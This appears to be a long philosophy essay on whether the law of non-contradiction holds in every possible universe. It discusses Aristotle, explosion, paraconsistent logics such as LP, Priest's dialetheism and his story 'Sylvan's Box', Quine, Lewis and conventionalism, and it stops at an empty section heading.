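# Whether the laws of logic hold in every possible universe or depend on features of ours

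## What the law says and what "universal" could mean

The law of non-contradiction is the principle that a statement and its negation are never both true in the same sense and at the same time. If it is true that a door is shut, it is not also true that the door is not shut. The law is part of classical logic, the standard logic, in which every statement is either true or false and never both. Most Western philosophers since Aristotle have accepted the law without argument, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998), few have made a sustained attempt to defend it.

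We can describe a universe with stronger gravity or with particles that ours lacks, but philosophers disagree about whether a universe could have a different logic or arithmetic. Some think no universe could break the law, because a description that breaks it fails to describe anything. Others think logic reflects very general features of our universe, and that physics could in principle give us a reason to revise it. The two camps often talk past each other, partly because the law has several formulations and partly because "universal" has several meanings.

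### Aristotle's law and its later forms

Aristotle gives the classic statement of the law of non-contradiction in Book IV of the *Metaphysics*: nothing can both have and lack the same attribute at the same time and in the same respect. He adds that we should presuppose any further qualifications needed to meet verbal objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* illustrates the need for these qualifications. Someone can be a pitcher and not a pitcher if the word means a baseball player the first time and a jug the second. A table can be actually red and potentially not red, but it cannot be actually red and actually not red at the same time. Aristotle himself discusses a person who touches one object with crossed fingers and feels two objects but sees one. He replies that the two appearances do not come to the same sense under the same conditions.

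Philosophers now call this kind of reply parameterisation, which means removing an apparent contradiction by supplying a respect that the speaker left out. For example, elephants can be called both big and not big because they are big for land animals but not big next to planets. The method is often right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that assuming in advance that it is always right begs the question. Someone who answers every apparent contradiction by postulating a respect that nobody can identify has made the law immune to counterexample by stipulation.

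Aristotle held that geometers and students of nature use the law only within their own subjects, but that it is true of everything that exists, and nature is only one kind of existing thing. Some of his opponents argued against the law because they saw everything around them changing and concluded that no statement about it was simply true. Aristotle replied, in part, that they had drawn a conclusion about the whole universe from the small part of the sensible world immediately around us. The same objection applies to anyone who infers from our universe that the law holds in every universe.

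The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) explains that scholars since the logician Jan Łukasiewicz (1910) have distinguished three versions of the law in Aristotle's text. One is psychological: nobody can believe that the same thing is and is not. I take it that no universe's logic depends on what people in it can believe.

The other two versions matter more here. The version about things is that nothing can be both F and not F, whatever property F stands for. The version about truth is that opposite assertions are never both true. Modern logicians usually write the law as not-(p and not-p), where p stands for any statement.

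These are closely related but not interchangeable. Aristotle wrote that it is *impossible* for a thing to be F and not F, and the bare formula leaves out "impossible" along with the references to time and respect. A universe could just happen to satisfy the formula, and we could conclude nothing about other universes from that. The claim about truth also needs statements to apply to. A universe of stones contains no statements, though its stones are still round or not round, so the claim has to be about our statements describing that universe.

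### Excluded middle and explosion

Excluded middle, written "p or not-p", is the principle that at least one of a statement and its negation is true. Non-contradiction says that at most one is true, so the two principles together imply that exactly one is. Only a statement and its own negation obey both principles. For example, "the dog is black all over" and "the dog is white all over" cannot both be true, but both are false if the dog is brown.

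Excluded middle has always been less secure than noncontradiction. Aristotle tested it with the pair "there will be a sea-battle tomorrow" and "there will not be a sea-battle tomorrow". Nobody in the debate over this example thinks both could be true, but Boethius and Łukasiewicz read Aristotle as denying that either is true yet. Other commentators read him as holding only that neither outcome is settled.

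Contradictions are so serious in classical logic because of a further rule, explosion, under which every statement follows from a contradiction. Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb (2004) give the usual proof in the introduction to their collection *The Law of Non-Contradiction*. Let p be any statement and q any other, however absurd.

1. p and not-p. (This is the assumption.)
2. p. (From line 1, which asserts both halves.)
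3. p or q. (From line 2, since an "or" statement needs only one true side.)
4. Not-p. (From line 1 again.)
5. q. (From lines 3 and 4: at least one of p and q is true, and line 4 rules out p.)

If a universe contained one true contradiction, and classical logic applied to it, every statement about that universe would be true. It would be true, for example, that snow there is white, that it is green, and that there is none. Under classical logic, then, a contradiction could not be confined to one part of a universe.

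Explosion is more recent than the law of non-contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) finds nobody in antiquity who endorsed it, credits the five-line argument to the twelfth-century logician William of Soissons, and says that explosion became orthodox in the late nineteenth century. A paraconsistent logic is any logic in which explosion fails, so that a contradiction does not make everything true. Critics usually object to line 5, as logicians of the Cologne School did in the late fifteenth century, because line 4 rules out p only if p and not-p cannot both be true, and line 1 assumes that they are.

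Scientists sometimes reason as if explosion failed. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy. Maxwell's equations, which the model also used, imply that an orbiting electron must radiate. Physicists did not derive every claim about electrons from this contradiction. This is an example of sensible reasoning with a defective theory, and it is not evidence that any atom was ever in a contradictory state.

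### A third value, read in two ways

Suppose a statement can have a middle value (M) besides true (T) and false (F). We will leave open for now what M means. The tables for "not", "and" and "or" are then as follows.

| p | not-p | p and q, if q is T | p and q, if q is M | p and q, if q is F | p or q, if q is T | p or q, if q is M | p or q, if q is F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | T | M | F | T | T | T |
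| M | M | M | M | F | T | M | M |
| F | T | F | F | F | T | M | F |

"Not" swaps T and F and leaves M unchanged. With the values ranked F, M, T from lowest to highest, "and" takes the lower of its two values and "or" takes the higher.

When p is T or F, "p and not-p" is F and its negation, "not-(p and not-p)", is T, as in classical logic. When p is M, not-p is also M, so "p and not-p" and its negation are both M. Whether the law still holds depends not only on the tables but also on which values count as acceptable, meaning the values that a valid argument must preserve from its premises to its conclusion.

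In strong Kleene logic, only T is acceptable, and M means "neither true nor false". A contradiction is never acceptable, since "p and not-p" never has the value T. But "not-(p and not-p)" is not always acceptable either, since it has the value M whenever p does. "p or not-p" fails in the same cases. Both formulas fail because some statements are neither true nor false; no statement in this logic is both. Explosion remains valid, but only because its premises are never acceptable together.

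The philosopher Graham Priest's logic LP, short for "logic of paradox", has the same tables, but M now means "both true and false" and counts as acceptable along with T. This reverses the results. "Not-(p and not-p)" is never F, so it is always acceptable, but "p and not-p" is also acceptable whenever p is M. Explosion fails when p is M and q is F, because p and not-p are then both acceptable while q is not. The same values invalidate the step from "p or q" and "not-p" to "q", which is line 5 of the proof. They also invalidate the step from p and "if p then q" to q, if "if p then q" is defined as "not-p or q". Losing that step is a serious drawback, and some logicians add a different conditional to keep it.

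Beall points out that LP and classical logic have the same logical truths, meaning formulas that are always acceptable, and differ only in which arguments they validate. A list of a universe's logical truths would therefore not be enough to tell which of the two governs it. "The law holds" can mean that the formula "not-(p and not-p)" is always acceptable, or that no contradiction is ever acceptable. LP meets only the first condition, and strong Kleene logic meets only the second.

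Greg Restall, in a chapter of the volume by Priest and colleagues, makes a similar distinction in terms of what people accept and reject. Rejecting "p and not-p" leads to accepting its negation only with the help of some version of excluded middle. Conversely, someone may accept "not-(p and not-p)" in every case and still accept a contradiction, unless something else obliges them to reject it. Priest defends dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, and also accepts every instance of the formula. The question about universes concerns the law as an exclusion of contradictions. A universe with a few true contradictions would not fit Aristotle's law, even if the formula held everywhere in it.

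Being able to write down these tables does not show that such a universe is possible. Beall sorts the users of paraconsistent logic by how literally they take its models. Most treat models with true contradictions as useful mathematics and deny that they represent real possibilities. A second group thinks that contradictions could have been true but that none are. Dialetheists think that some are true.

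### Four claims about logic

People who doubt that logic is universal may have any of four claims in mind:

- Logic is contingent: its laws are true but could have been false.
- Logic is empirical: we know, support or revise its laws on the evidence of experience.
- Logic is revisable: we might rationally give up a law that we now accept.
- Logic is local: different subject matters suit different logics.

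The claim that the laws of logic are contingent is about how reality could have been, the claim that they are empirical is about our evidence, and the claim that they are revisable is about our conduct as reasoners. It is easy to infer one of these claims from another, but most such inferences are invalid.

The best-known obstacle to them is the sentence "water is H2O". Chemists had to discover this by experiment and could not have learned it by reflecting on the word "water". Yet on the account that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made influential in the 1970s, it could not have been otherwise. "Water" refers to the same substance when we talk about other possibilities as when we talk about the actual world. If another universe has a clear, drinkable liquid with a different composition, that liquid is not water, even though it resembles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties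 of Modality* (2012) gives the parallel case of gold. We know only empirically that its atomic number is 79, but it could not have existed with a different one.

Some contingent truths also seem knowable without empirical evidence. Suppose I stipulate that "Julius" names whoever in fact invented the zip. I then need no further evidence to know that Julius, if he exists, invented the zip. But he might not have invented it, so what I know is contingent. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson interpret such examples differently from Kripke. They argue that each of these sentences expresses two propositions, one necessary and one contingent, and that no single proposition is both necessary and knowable only by experience. Even on their view, learning that a sentence needs empirical support does not settle whether it could have been false in Kripke's sense.

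An experiment might therefore give us reason to drop a classical law of logic without showing that the correct law varies from universe to universe, because the replacement might hold in all of them. The fact that we could rationally revise a law gives even less support to the idea that it varies. A mathematician who finds a gap in a long proof is rational to stop accepting the theorem, but if the theorem is true, it is still necessarily true.

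Otávio Bueno and Mark Colyvan, also writing in the collection by Priest and colleagues, defend a modest form of the empirical claim. They hold that considerations from outside logic, including empirical ones, can play a part in revising logical principles. Their view does not require that experience justify those principles in the first place, which they regard as a much stronger thesis. They answer the worry that one needs logic to choose a logic by saying that one can hold some logic fixed for the sake of the argument, a methodological decision that can be reversed later.

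Bueno and Colyvan add a version of the local claim: they would restrict Alfred Tarski's test for validity to a chosen domain. Tarski had required that a valid argument stay valid under any uniform replacement of its non-logical words, whatever the new words are about. Bueno and Colyvan's main example is quantum mechanics, where they think the distributive law, the classical rule that "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to "(p and q) or (p and r)", gives wrong results. But logic could vary between domains without varying between universes. If one logic is right for electrons and another for furniture, that might be true in every universe that has both.

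### Kinds of necessity, universes and possible worlds

The strength of the claim "No universe could break the law" depends on which kind of possibility "could" refers to. Something is physically necessary if the laws of nature guarantee it, as they guarantee that nothing travels faster than light. It is metaphysically necessary if it is true in every way things could have been at all, as it is that gold has atomic number 79. It is logically necessary, on the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if it follows from the laws of logic.

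Most philosophers take physical necessity to be weaker than metaphysical necessity, so that the laws of nature could have been different. Some deny this. Sydney Shoemaker argued that a property's causal powers are essential to it, since we know properties only through their effects. On this view, if the bodies in an imagined universe disobey our law of gravitation, they have a similar property, which philosophers call "schmass", instead of mass. An opponent can reply that the absence of schmass is itself one of our laws, so the imagined universe still breaks one. The dispute matters less than it may seem for thought experiments about alien physics. If the necessity of our laws is conditional on the existence of the properties they mention, both sides can allow a universe that behaves differently from ours, and they disagree over whether it contains our properties.

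Calling the laws of logic logically necessary does not settle whether they hold in every possible universe. By the standard definition, a truth is logically necessary if it follows from the laws of logic. The laws trivially follow from themselves, so they are logically necessary whatever they turn out to be. The definition also leaves open which logic to use, and a contradiction that is logically impossible by classical standards need not be so by the standards of LP. Kit Fine instead defines logical necessity as the kind of metaphysical necessity that comes from the nature of logical notions such as "not" and "and". Logically necessary truths are then metaphysically necessary by definition, and the dispute is over whether the classical laws are among them. On either definition, the substantive question is whether the classical laws are metaphysically necessary, meaning that they hold however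 reality could have been.

Here, a universe is a whole physical reality with its own laws, and a possible world is a complete way that everything could have been. A single possible world might contain many universes, each with different physics. "The law holds in every universe" may then mean every universe that exists, or every universe that could have existed. Only the second, stronger claim makes the law necessary, and even a survey of all existing universes could not prove it.

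In the classical account, as Beall describes it, a world is complete and consistent, meaning that for each statement, either it or its negation is true there, but never both. If that is part of what "possible world" means, the law of non-contradiction holds in all possible worlds by definition, and someone who doubts the law learns nothing from this about what reality could be like. Imagination is also an unreliable guide to what is possible. Before the relevant chemistry, nobody could rule out by reasoning alone that gold had atomic number 78, although on Kripke's account gold could not have had that number. Someone who seems to picture a universe with a true contradiction may likewise be describing something impossible that reasoning has not yet ruled out.

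## Whether a universe with a true contradiction can be described

Suppose someone describes a universe containing a box that is both empty and not empty. Most arguments that no universe could break the law of non-contradiction start with an objection to such a description. Critics say that the speaker has said nothing definite, has implied every statement, has changed the meaning of "not" without saying so, or has only seemed to imagine what they describe.

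### Aristotle's argument from meaning

Aristotle did not think that anyone could prove the law of non-contradiction. Every proof starts from something, so a demand to prove everything leads to an endless regress. In the *Metaphysics*, he could see no principle with a better claim to be a starting point, so he offered what he called a negative demonstration instead. The defender of the law waits for the opponent to say something meaningful to both the opponent and other people, then argues that the opponent has already accepted the law. Aristotle compares an opponent who says nothing to a vegetable and has no argument against such a person.

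His example is the word "man".

1. The opponent uses the word "man" and means something by it.
2. A word that means something means one thing, or a limited number of things for which we could introduce separate words. Let "man" mean "two-footed animal".
3. "Being a man" does not mean the same as "not being a man".
4. So if it is true to say of something that it is a man, it must be a two-footed animal.
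5. "Must" means that it is impossible for the thing not to be a two-footed animal.
6. So it cannot be true at the same time that the thing is a man and that it is not a man.

Someone who denies the law can accept the first four lines but object to the step from line 5 to line 6. According to line 5, it is not possible for the thing to lack two feet. Line 6 follows only if "it is not possible" excludes "it is possible", and to assume this is to apply the law to a statement about possibility. An opponent who thinks some statements are true together with their negations will ask why this statement could not be one of them.

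The best-known critique is by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. In *On the Principle of Contradiction in Aristotle* (1910, translated 1971), he thought that the argument about "man" established at most a principle of double negation: if something is B, it is not not-B. He said that contradictory objects, such as the greatest prime number, obey that principle but not the law of non-contradiction. This objection depends on the assumption that there are truths about objects that cannot exist, and many logicians would deny that there is any greatest prime number to have properties.

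Łukasiewicz's other objections do not need that assumption. Aristotle also argues that a thing whose essence is to be B cannot have an essence that is not B, because it would then have no single essence. Łukasiewicz answers that this would protect only essences. It would not rule out a man who is both pale and not pale, since being pale is not part of what it is to be a man. He adds that Aristotle supports the point by reduction to absurdity, which already relies on the law of non-contradiction, because it rejects an assumption that leads to something false on the grounds that keeping it would produce a contradiction.

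Łukasiewicz's most important objection is that Aristotle often argues only against the view that every statement is true together with its negation. Aristotle says that if all contradictory statements were true of the same thing, then the same thing would be a warship, a wall and a man. He also asks why someone who denies the law walks to Megara instead of staying at home and thinking that he is walking there, and why such a person avoids wells if he believes that falling into one is no more bad than good. These are good arguments against that view, but Łukasiewicz points out that a person can deny the law without believing that everything is contradictory, least of all the facts that we rely on in practical life. Those facts might be consistent even in the universe with the contradictory box.

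Later versions of the argument have the same gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Avicenna, the eleventh-century Persian philosopher, who said that anyone who obstinately denies the law of non-contradiction should be plunged into fire, since to such a person fire and non-fire are supposedly the same. In Robert Fogelin's *Why Obey the Laws of Logic?*, the denier in effect permits us to put "it is not the case that" in front of anything he says. But only someone who saw no difference between any statement and its negation would have to permit this. J. M. E. McTaggart argued more generally that a claim has meaning only if it rules something out, and that a claim which did not rule out its negation would rule out nothing. In the opening chapter of the collection by Priest and colleagues, Graham Priest replies that the law fails even if only some claims do not rule out their negations,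 whereas McTaggart's argument requires that no claim does. He also denies that a meaningful claim must rule something out. "Everything is true" rules out nothing, but we understand it well enough to know that it is false.

Łukasiewicz did not conclude that we should abandon the law. According to Pouivet's *Lukasiewicz* (1999), he came to regard it as more an ethical principle than a logical one. In his 1910 book he valued it as a weapon against error and lies. If that were the only argument for the law, we would have a good reason to hold one another to it, but no reason to think that it constrains universes in which nobody speaks.

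### The contradictions that dialetheists accept

Dialetheists think that some contradictions are true, but they do not usually claim that tables are both red and not red. One of Priest's two main examples in his chapter is the Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then things are as it states, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it states, so it is true. This reasoning depends on the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it states. Priest concludes that the Liar is both true and false.

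Most logicians restrict the principle about truth or deny that the Liar has a truth value. Priest replies that their consistent theories are complicated and contrived, and that each seems to face new versions of the paradox. His own theory keeps the simple principle, and when it is suitably formulated, logicians can prove that its contradictions do not spread into arithmetic. He thinks that simplicity, fruitfulness and success in solving problems can together outweigh inconsistency. He concedes that somebody might find a better consistent theory in a hundred years, and says we should then change our minds.

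His other example is about motion. When Priest walks out of a room, for an instant he has one foot inside and one outside, with his centre of gravity exactly in the plane of the doorway. He argues that because the situation is symmetrical, he must be either both in the room and not in it, or neither in it nor not in it. The second option is also a contradiction, because it means that he is not in the room and also not "not in the room".

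This example is weaker than the Liar. The argument works only if a symmetrical situation needs a symmetrical answer, but our use of "in" need not be symmetrical. If being in a room means having more than half your body inside, then Priest is not in the room at that instant. We may never have settled what "in" means for such cases, but that would only be a fact about our language.

The example of a person halfway through a door requires motion, so it could not occur in a universe without it. The Liar argument uses no facts about physics, so if it succeeds in our universe, it is hard to see how it could fail for a sentence in another.

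Priest agrees that true contradictions must be rare. We constantly infer q from "p or q" and "not p". This inference can lead us from truth to untruth only when p is both true and false, and it hardly ever misleads us. People sometimes defend the law of non-contradiction by a similar induction from ordinary cases. Socrates is never both seated and not seated, for example, and Brisbane is in Australia and not also outside it. Priest replies that these examples come from too narrow a range. For centuries mathematicians thought that a whole must be larger than any of its parts, and they dismissed the apparent counterexample of the even numbers, which can be paired one to one with all the whole numbers. They now accept that the principle holds only for finite collections. The examples used in the induction also all come from our universe, so even a perfect record would leave open whether the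 law holds in others.

### Whether one contradiction would make everything true

The critic can also argue from explosion, the classical rule that every statement follows from a contradiction. If the box is both empty and not empty, then every statement about its universe is true, including the statement that there is no box. So nobody has described a universe that contains just one strange box.

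The weak point is the rule of explosion. Let p be "Priest is in the room", said at the instant he is in the doorway, and let q be "Priest is a fried egg", his own example of something nobody should believe. In Priest's logic LP, we can treat p as both true and false and q as only false. The first four lines of the proof of explosion are then true, though some are also false. The fifth line, q, is not true, and the step to it fails because the truth of not-p does not rule out p.

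A classical logician will reply that nothing could be both true and false, so the valuation is only a formal device that describes no possible situation. Priest admits that the valuation does not prove that explosion fails. He claims only that nobody can assume explosion without first assuming that truth and falsity exclude each other. I see no way for the classical logician to get around this, since anyone who has already shown that truth and falsity exclude each other doesn't need the argument from explosion.

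### Putnam's fallback

Hilary Putnam had argued that quantum mechanics gave us reason to revise classical logic. But in *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth* (1978), he argued that it could never be rational to give up one weak principle: not every statement is both true and false. He called this the minimal principle of contradiction.

Priest accepts Putnam's principle. He distinguishes believing some contradictions from believing all of them, and says that it would be irrational to believe that he is a fried egg, let alone that he both is and is not one. Aristotle's arguments also defend Putnam's principle much better than they defend the full law of non-contradiction. If someone accepts every statement, we learn nothing from what he says, and we need to explain why he still avoids falling into wells.

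But the rules of LP do not guarantee even the minimal principle. We can treat every simple statement as both true and false without breaking any of those rules, and every statement built from them with "not", "and" and "or" then also comes out both true and false. JC Beall, in his introduction to the collection by Priest and colleagues, notes that even classical logic's usual informal definition of validity does not rule out a world in which every statement is true. Under that definition, an argument is valid if no world makes its premises true and its conclusion untrue. A world in which every statement was true would contain no untrue conclusions, so it could not invalidate any argument. Classical logicians exclude this trivial world by requiring worlds to be consistent.

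The trivial universe is the best case for the view that some universes cannot be described. Every description would be true of it, including "this universe is not trivial" and "this universe is exactly like ours", so we could not use any description to distinguish it from another universe. This objection does not apply to a universe with one contradictory box, because most descriptions of that universe would be false and not also true.

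Putnam's claim is also about what we could rationally believe. It rules out a trivial universe only if we assume that a universe must be one way rather than another. That assumption is reasonable, but it is a claim about universes, not about how we should reason.

### Whether denying the law changes the subject

In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), W. V. Quine imagined a dispute between someone who accepts an occasional contradiction and a critic who warns that every conclusion will then follow. The first person proposes changing the rules of logic to prevent this. Quine thought that both were wrong to believe they were still discussing negation. Once they treated some sentences of the form "p and not-p" as true, and stopped drawing every conclusion from them, their "not" was no longer recognisable as negation. He concluded that someone who tries to deny the law of non-contradiction only changes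 the subject.

The argument's first premise is that "not" gets its meaning partly from the laws it obeys. The second is that a person who accepts "p and not-p" does not use the word according to those laws. It follows that this person means something else by "not" and has not denied the law of non-contradiction. Quine supported the first premise with a point about translation. If a linguist translates speakers of an unfamiliar language as calmly asserting obvious contradictions, it is much more likely that the linguist has mistranslated a word than that the speakers believe the contradictions.

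Priest replies that two logicians with different accounts of validity can disagree about the same thing, just as two physicists with different accounts of motion can. His rules for "not" support him. In LP, not-p is true exactly when p is false, and false exactly when p is true. A classical logician accepts both clauses but denies that a statement can be both true and false. This looks like a disagreement about truth and falsity rather than about the meaning of "not".

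Some classical logicians prefer a different clause, on which not-p is true exactly when p is *not true*. With this clause, if p and not-p are both true, then p is both true and not true. They say this is impossible, but it is itself a contradiction, and whether contradictions are impossible is the point at issue.

If the laws of "not" include explosion, Quine's first premise also has the odd consequence that Aristotle was not talking about negation when he defended the law of non-contradiction. Explosion became orthodox only in the late nineteenth century, and Priest traces this to the account of negation that George Boole, Gottlob Frege and others promoted. A follower of Quine could avoid this consequence by including the law of non-contradiction, but not explosion, in the meaning of "not". They could then no longer object to a dialetheist merely for rejecting explosion.

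Michael Resnik, also writing in the collection by Priest and colleagues, doubts that the question about meaning has an answer. Suppose a mathematician who has always accepted indirect proofs decides to accept only constructive ones, which show how to find the things they claim exist. Resnik sees no fact of the matter about whether she has revised her logic while keeping the meanings of "not" and "or", or has changed those meanings. If he is right, Quine cannot establish that the dialetheist has changed the subject, nor can Priest establish the opposite.

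Even if Quine is right that dialetheists change the meaning of "not", this does not settle whether a statement could be both true and false in some universe. We can introduce a new word, "nit", and stipulate that nit-p is true exactly when p is false. We can then ask whether any universe contains a box that is both empty and nit-empty. If a statement can be both true and false, perhaps one does. If no statement can be both, "nit" behaves exactly like the classical "not", and no universe contains such a box.

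David Lewis, who was firmly convinced of the law of non-contradiction, treated his dispute with Priest as a real disagreement about the world rather than a verbal one. In a January 2001 letter to Priest, he described it as a stalemate over whether our world might, as far as we know, be contradictory.

### The empty box with something in it

The argument from conceivability is that if a universe with a true contradiction were possible, somebody could coherently conceive of one, but nobody can, so no such universe is possible. Priest (1997) attacked the premise that nobody can conceive of one by writing a short story, *Sylvan's Box*.

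The narrator, Priest himself, visits the farm of his friend Richard Sylvan, an Australian logician who has recently died. (Sylvan really did die in 1996, and Priest visited the farm that December, but he invented the rest of the plot.) While helping the literary executor, Nick Griffin, sort Sylvan's papers, he finds a small cardboard box labelled "Impossible Object". He opens it and finds that it is completely empty and also has a carved wooden figurine fixed to its base. He checks that it is not a trick of the light and confirms by touch what he has seen. Griffin looks inside and is equally astonished. He suggests that something which happens to particles in quantum experiments might have happened to a large object. They consider what governments and corporations would do with the box, and cannot decide whether to make it public. In the end they put it in the narrator's car and he drives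 away with it, and they also bury it behind the house.

Priest follows the story with a comprehension test. Readers can easily answer that Sylvan was not at the farmhouse, that the box was both empty and not empty, that Griffin left the property once, and that the box was not shot off to the moon at the end. Priest thinks these answers show how we reason about the story. If we reasoned with explosion, we would have to conclude that the box did go to the moon.

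Priest also argues that we cannot divide the story into consistent parts and reason about each separately, as Lewis had proposed for inconsistent fiction. The box would be empty in one part and contain a figurine in another, but neither part alone would explain the characters' astonishment, which comes from seeing that the box is empty and occupied at once.

Daniel Nolan, in *A Consistent Reading of "Sylvan's Box"*, points out that the story also makes sense if the narrator is wrong. On this reading, Priest and Griffin come to believe they have found a contradictory object, perhaps because the box has a strange effect on people or because both men are deranged. The narrator has just been reading papers about contradictions, so the idea is already on his mind. When he insists that the box was no illusion, we learn only that he thinks so. This reading explains everyone's behavior without anything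 impossible happening.

Nolan does not think this settles much. He thinks some fictions are inconsistent, and he accepts that most readers first read the story as Priest does. Priest needs only one good reading on which the box is contradictory, even if there is also a consistent one. Nolan adds that other stories would be harder to read as consistent, such as one told in the third person, or one in which the contradiction had many effects that did not depend on anybody's beliefs.

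That last suggestion identifies what is missing from Priest's description, which tells us a lot about how the characters react to the box but almost nothing about how the box behaves. The narrator says that he cannot explain what it looks like, and compares it to sitting in a stationary train and feeling that it is moving. Suppose he had filled the box with sand. Would it have held as much as an empty box, or less, because the figurine took up some of the space? If the answer is "both", then the amount of sand left over is contradictory too, and so is its weight on a set of scales. The contradiction would spread through ordinary cause and effect, though not to everything, as it would if explosion held. Anyone describing a universe with such a box in full would have to say where the spread stops.

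Even if the story is coherent, it may not describe something possible, and Priest does not argue that it does. He calls the world of the story an *impossible* world, meaning one in which something logically false holds, and he notes that contradictions are logically false according to most logics, including many paraconsistent ones. Nolan concludes more generally that if there are fictions about the logically impossible, we should stop treating the limits of representation as the limits of possibility. The story is therefore a good reply to anyone who argues that contradictions are impossible because we cannot conceive of them. But this reply depends on separating conceivability from possibility, so nobody can then use the story as evidence that the box is possible.

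Priest also sees no reason, apart from ones that beg the question, to think that impossible worlds are a different kind of thing from merely possible ones. Whether we think possible worlds are abstract constructions, sets of sentences or something else, we can say the same of impossible worlds. Even if this is true, it does not make impossible worlds any more possible. A set of sentences about a round square exists just as much as one about a round table, but no universe could match the first set.

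### Why Lewis refused to debate

Priest and Beall invited Lewis to contribute to their 2004 collection. He declined in a short letter of July 1999, which the editors later printed as a chapter, together with part of his 2001 letter. Lewis wrote that the debate over the law of non-contradiction "instantly reaches deadlock". He argued that a debate needs common ground, which cannot fairly include the principles in dispute. The undisputed principles, in his view, are so much less certain than the law that it hardly matters whether someone could use them to defend it successfully.

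The arguments above support much of what Lewis says in this refusal. The law's defenders assume it in Aristotle's account of "must", in reduction to absurdity, and in the requirement that truth and falsity exclude each other. Lewis thinks we should expect this if the law is more certain than anything we could use to support it. A failed proof of a basic principle is not evidence against the principle. Priest can answer that people were once just as certain that a whole is larger than its parts. Lewis has no argument that his own certainty is of a better kind, and he does not claim to have one.

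In the second letter, Lewis raised a more specific difficulty. He had become convinced, partly by "Sylvan's Box", that he could and did reason about impossible situations. But he thought paraconsistent logic was irrelevant to this, because it allows some reasoning about blatantly impossible situations, whereas he reasoned about subtly impossible ones and rejected any supposition that led to a blatant impossibility. He understood what it would be to give up reductio ad absurdum altogether, but not how to use it on some occasions and not on others.

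The same question arises for Priest's comprehension test. A reader who knows that Griffin left the property once will reject the suggestion that he stayed there throughout, because it contradicts the story, but will not reject the claim that the box contains a figurine because it contradicts the box being empty. In his 2004 chapter, Priest answers that there is no general test for when a contradiction is acceptable, just as there is none for other claims, and that we have to weigh each case on its merits. This may be correct, but it does not resolve Lewis's difficulty.

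### Whether the law is true by convention

Conventionalists think that the law holds in every universe because of how we use the word "not". Rudolf Carnap, in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), held that people may choose any logical rules for a language, provided that they state them clearly. A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), said that logical truths record our determination to use words in a certain way and tell us nothing about the world. Jared Warren revived the position in *Shadows of Syntax* (2020), arguing that the rules of inference speakers follow determine what their logical words mean, and that this makes the rules valid.

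Fogelin defends a closely related view, which he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, the word "not" turns a true statement into a false one and a false statement into a true one, but does not stand for anything. "And" joins two statements into one that is true only if both of them are. With these meanings, "p and not-p" is false whatever p is about, and its negation is always true. So we can be certain that it is not both raining and not raining, but we learn nothing about the weather from this. Fogelin concludes that the law of non-contradiction does not constrain reality, and that it is a mistake to picture it as a stricter law than those of physics.

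Conventionalists say that the law of non-contradiction depends on our conventions, but deny that it would have been false if we had spoken differently. If we had used the word "seven" for the number six, the sentence "insects have seven legs" would have been true, but insects would still have had six legs. Similarly, people with other rules for "not" could truly utter the words "it is raining and not raining", but they would not mean what we mean by them. When we describe another universe, we use our own words, and the rules for those words apply to whatever we say about it.

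Fogelin concedes that none of this is a proof. His table for "not" has two rows, one for when p is true and one for when it is false. Someone might ask for a third row, for when p is both. Any argument for leaving that row out seems to rely on the law of non-contradiction. So for a convention to explain why the law holds, there must be no sentences that are both true and false. Dialetheists think there are some, and a rule of language does not prevent a sentence such as the Liar from being one of them.

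Quine raised a different problem in *Truth by Convention* (1936), following a puzzle that Lewis Carroll had published in 1895. There are infinitely many logical truths, so we cannot have adopted them one at a time. We would have to adopt general conventions, for example that every statement of the form "not-(p and not-p)" counts as true. To apply this convention to a statement about rain, we reason that all statements of this form are true, that the statement about rain has this form, and that it is therefore true. But this is a logical inference. If its validity comes from another convention, we need a further inference to apply that one, and so on without end. Conventions therefore cannot be the source of all logic, since we need logic to apply them.

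The usual reply is that people can follow a rule without first stating it and deducing what to do. Children speak grammatically before they have heard of grammar, and Resnik makes the same comparison, saying that people who draw inferences need not consult the laws that logicians formulate, even unconsciously. Quine anticipated this reply. He granted that we might adopt conventions through our behaviour, but asked what calling them conventions adds to the observation that we firmly accept certain statements.

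Warren answers that we add an explanation, namely that the rules people follow in practice give words their meanings, and those meanings make the accepted statements true. His account avoids the regress because speakers never have to deduce their practice from a stated rule. But it does not address Fogelin's third row, since a dialetheist can agree that use determines meaning and still say that our use of "not" gives it the meaning it has in LP.

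Conventionalism also makes the answer depend on how people actually reason, and Resnik calls it controversial whether classical logic describes this. Very few people who discover a contradiction in their beliefs infer whatever they like from it, though classical logic permits this. If a paraconsistent logic fit our practice better, a conventionalist would have to say that its rules hold in every universe, for the same reason that the classical rules were supposed to.

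### Rejecting the law without making it contingent

A dialetheist can deny that the law of non-contradiction is a necessary truth without accepting that it holds in some universes and fails in others. The dialetheist may think that LP is the right logic for every possible world, in which case the classical logician is wrong about all of them in the same way. The two then disagree about which logic is universal, but both deny that logic is contingent.

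At the end of "Sylvan's Box", Priest defines an impossible world as one in which some logical truth is false, meaning that its negation is true, though the logical truth may also be true there. He sees no good reason, independent of experience, to be sure that our world is not impossible in this sense. Since LP has the same logical truths as classical logic, someone could believe that our universe contains true contradictions and still accept all those truths.

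Which contradictions are true might vary between universes even if the logic did not. If Priest is right that a person walking through a doorway is, at some instant, both in the room and not in it, then universes where things move contain true contradictions, and a universe where nothing ever moves perhaps contains none. "No contradiction is true" might then be true of the motionless universe and false of ours. But this difference would be contingent, as the existence of rivers is, and the same rules of reasoning would apply to both universes.

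Philosophers who consider the law of non-contradiction contingent think that it is true in our universe but could be false in others. They need to explain what about our universe makes the law true here. Neither the contradictions that Priest accepts as true nor the conventions of English provide that explanation.

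## Whether logic describes a structure the world might have lacked

According to logical realism, the law of non-contradiction holds in our universe because logic is about the world, as physics is, but is more general. On this view, the world contains objects with properties, and logic describes what follows from that. Few philosophers are logical realists, and those who are disagree about whether the world could have lacked this structure.

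### Descartes and Mill

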